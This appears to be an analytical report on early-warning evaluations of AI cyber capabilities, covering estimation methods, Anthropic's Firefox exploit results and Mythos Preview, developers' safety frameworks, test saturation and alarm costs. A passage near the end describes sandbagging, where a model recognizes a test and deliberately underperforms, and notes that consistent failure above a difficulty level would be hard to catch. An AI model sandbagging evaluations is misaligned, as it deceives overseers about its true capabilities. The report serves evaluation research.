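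The other method, *expert best-of-N*, measures how much human help an agent needs. At each step the agent proposes N actions, and an expert picks the best. Each choice supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, or about 3.3 bits for ten proposals. If the agent finishes the task with B bits of help in total, its estimated chance of finishing alone is about 2^(−B).

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues examined both methods later that year in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The estimates varied less than those from simple repeated attempts, but they were biased. The milestone method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N underestimated them even more, on every task.

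A made-up example shows the second bias. Suppose an agent proposes ten actions at each of five steps, and three would work. Working alone, it would finish the task 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of the time. The method counts only the action the expert picked, so its estimate is 0.1^5, or 0.001%, which is 243 times too low. The milestone method could go wrong because an agent that starts from someone else's solution lacks the notes and understanding it would have gained by doing the earlier work. The method also ignores routes that skip a milestone.

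In an early-warning test, underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it because it delays the warning. The amount of expert help a model needs could still be a useful trend if the bias stays about the same from model to model, but only until a model needs no expert. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete working exploit by morning.

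Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing from the statistical literature on estimating rare events. One standard technique, *splitting*, saves attempts that reach a rung unaided and continues each of them many times. In the Firefox test, about 38 of Opus 4.6's 250 attempts gained at least partial control, and two of those succeeded fully. Continuing each of the 38 twenty times would give 760 chances to observe the last stage and about 40 full successes at the same rate of progress. Those 40 would be less informative than 40 independent successes, because continuations from the same point tend to succeed or fail together. The method also needs at least a few attempts to reach the rung unaided.

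### Larger budgets and earlier checkpoints

Attackers may use many more tokens per attempt than evaluators do. AISI found models still improving at 50 million and 100 million tokens, so a test that stops earlier can miss a capability that already exists. Testing with a large token budget can also show what later models will do with less, because they may need far fewer tokens for the same task. But more tokens don't make up for a poor harness. GPT-5.5 completed an ExploitBench exploit only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding harness.

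How much effort to put into drawing out a model's best performance is a matter of judgement. Anthropic once specified 1% of compute, but in October 2024 it replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Testing checkpoints during training shortens the time between tests. This matters most for reinforcement learning, where a capability can appear within a single run, as in the puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues. A test just before release would find such a capability only after training had created it.

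A weak checkpoint result can also be falsely reassuring, because the finished model may be much stronger, as Mythos Preview was. Developers therefore need to allow a separate margin at each checkpoint for the remaining training. Testing every checkpoint with a large budget would be expensive, so a developer might run a short ladder often and the full test only when the result on a rung changes.

### The warning of March 2026

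Anthropic's Firefox results offer a rare chance to check a public warning against what happened next. On 6 March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues called the two working exploits that Opus 4.6 produced in a test costing about $4,000 "concerning". They wrote that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long, and that if it closed, Anthropic would need to consider additional safeguards.

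Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 32 days later. The warning was right about the direction and gave no date or probability.

A pass-or-fail test could have raised this alarm if it had used enough attempts and a low enough alarm level. At a true success rate of 0.8%, 250 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, while ten attempts have an 8% chance. An alarm set at 50% success would first have gone off for Mythos Preview, which already had the capability.

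Partial successes gave a clearer warning than full exploits, because Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control far more often than it wrote a full exploit. These results justified an alarm, but they would have led forecasters to expect a much smaller rise than the one that followed. A model that gained at least partial control in every attempt, but went on to a full exploit at the same rate as Opus 4.6, would have written a full exploit in only about 5% of attempts. The next model, Mythos Preview, did so in most of them.

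Outsiders could not use the partial results until April, when Anthropic published them in the document that introduced Mythos Preview. The March report gave only the number of full exploits. The test also had no established trend, because the researchers had moved to Firefox only after noticing in late 2025 that Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym. Developers could partly make up for a missing trend by running each new test on several older models as soon as they build it.

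Whether a month was enough depends on who had to respond. A developer can quickly decide against general release, and Anthropic had more direct evidence than the March result. According to *Section 1*, a set of independent notes on the Mythos Preview system card, an early version was in internal use from 24 February, ten days before the public warning, so the company could test the new model itself. Anthropic decided against general release, and *5 Takes on Mythos* reports that about 50 organizations received access.

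Securing a model inside the company takes longer. For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the highest cyber level in its framework. The evaluations behind this were only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI gave the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as another reason for these measures, so Astra's test results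 don't account for all of the delay.

Software maintainers needed more than a month to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. The open-weight model that later wrote exploits for complete versions of Firefox came out in August, about five months after the March warning. Maintainers had most of that time because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and other developers took a while to catch up. If a less cautious company had made the same jump and released its model immediately, maintainers would have had only the 32 days.

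### How three developers set their thresholds

By December 2026, the newest published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed most in how they handled cyber capabilities.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous level for cyber | None among its capability thresholds | Critical: exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
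| Earlier level | None for cyber | High, a lower level that already requires safeguards | An alert threshold set before the critical level |
| Size of margin | No figure | No figure | No figure, but adjustable if progress speeds up |
| Timing | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some stronger models | Model by model; Astra's assessment came during development | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again after important gains |

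Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the margin described above. Its alert thresholds are meant to flag when a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. The company also checks versions of a model after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and sometimes shorter forms of its early-warning tests. A jump could still happen during a round, before the check.

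*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added a set of thresholds called tracked capability levels. These mark smaller dangers that call for their own safeguards, unlike alert thresholds, which signal that a critical level is near. None of the tracked levels covers cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High means a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means one that could open unprecedented new routes. High can serve as an early warning of Critical only if the gap between the two levels is wide enough. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High before it reached its conclusion about Astra.

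OpenAI's threshold for Critical capabilities was more developed than its plan for responding to them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out that plan and that the framework said little about the tests themselves. After the Astra result, OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training.

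Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer and tests every three months. In October 2024 the company dropped the buffer, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely how large it should be. It also replaced the three-month schedule with tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements, because the old schedule had left teams too little time for thorough work.

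According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version separated what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

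Anthropic's current policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. According to *Section 1*, cyber capabilities led the company to restrict Mythos Preview, although its policy had no alarm level for them and did not require the restriction. This response worked, but it depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

A risk report every three to six months would be too slow to give early warning of new cyber capabilities by itself, since both jumps in exploit writing came within about two months. The system cards Anthropic publishes with new models did report the jumps, but by then the models were finished.

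### Worn-out tests and misleading rungs

Tests can become too easy for models within months. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The Firefox test also approached saturation quickly, with Mythos 5 scoring close to the maximum in June.

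A test works as an early warning if it signals danger before models score near the maximum. Once they do, it can't warn of the next danger, so evaluators need harder versions in reserve. Removing the two most exploitable bugs from the Firefox test let evaluators measure further progress, and switching the browser's sandbox back on would make the test harder still.

Lower rungs can saturate even sooner, as partial control on Firefox did once most attempts reached it. Evaluators can then track the share of attempts that advance from each rung to the next. A low share indicates a bottleneck, as it did for Opus 4.6, but evaluators can't tell from it when models will get past that step.

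A model might also recognize a test and deliberately perform badly, which is known as *sandbagging*. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research priority, and Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines sandbagging in its chemical and biological assessment. A ladder of increasingly difficult tasks offers a partial check, because a model that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones deserves a closer look. A model that consistently failed every task above a certain difficulty would be harder to catch.

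### Costs and false alarms

The March test was cheap, but detecting very low success rates with newer models is expensive. Mythos Preview cost $204 per attempt on ExploitBench. At that price, the 3,200 attempts in the last row of the margin table would cost about $650,000 for a single task. Ladders and splitting can reduce the number of attempts, and evaluators can save the largest tests for models that have already shown some progress on the lower rungs.

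Responding to an alarm is more burdensome than testing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, and its pauses delayed research. If every alarm led to measures like these, developers would have a strong reason to set the alarm level too high.

Early alarms will often turn out to be false. According to Google's model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. The same was true of Gemini 3 Pro before it. The first alert was therefore not followed by a critical capability in the next model, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the threshold indicates only that the critical level may be near.

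If responding to an alarm costs C and being unprepared would cost L, responding makes sense when the chance that the danger is real exceeds C/L. If those amounts are $20 million and $1 billion, the threshold is 2%, so an alarm could be worth acting on even if it were false 49 times out of 50. But people might well stop taking it seriously long before the fiftieth alarm. *5 Takes on Mythos* argues that something similar happened with cyber risk, which people dismissed for years as "just benchmarks".

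A staged response reduces this problem. The first alarm might lead only to more tests and to preparing safeguards, with pauses and release limits reserved for stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's framework allows another mild response, in which the company may move the alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold prevents needless alarms if it was too low. But if the dangerous level is unchanged, raising the threshold also narrows the margin between them, and the evidence for doing so may come from the same lower rungs that failed to predict how well Mythos Preview would do.
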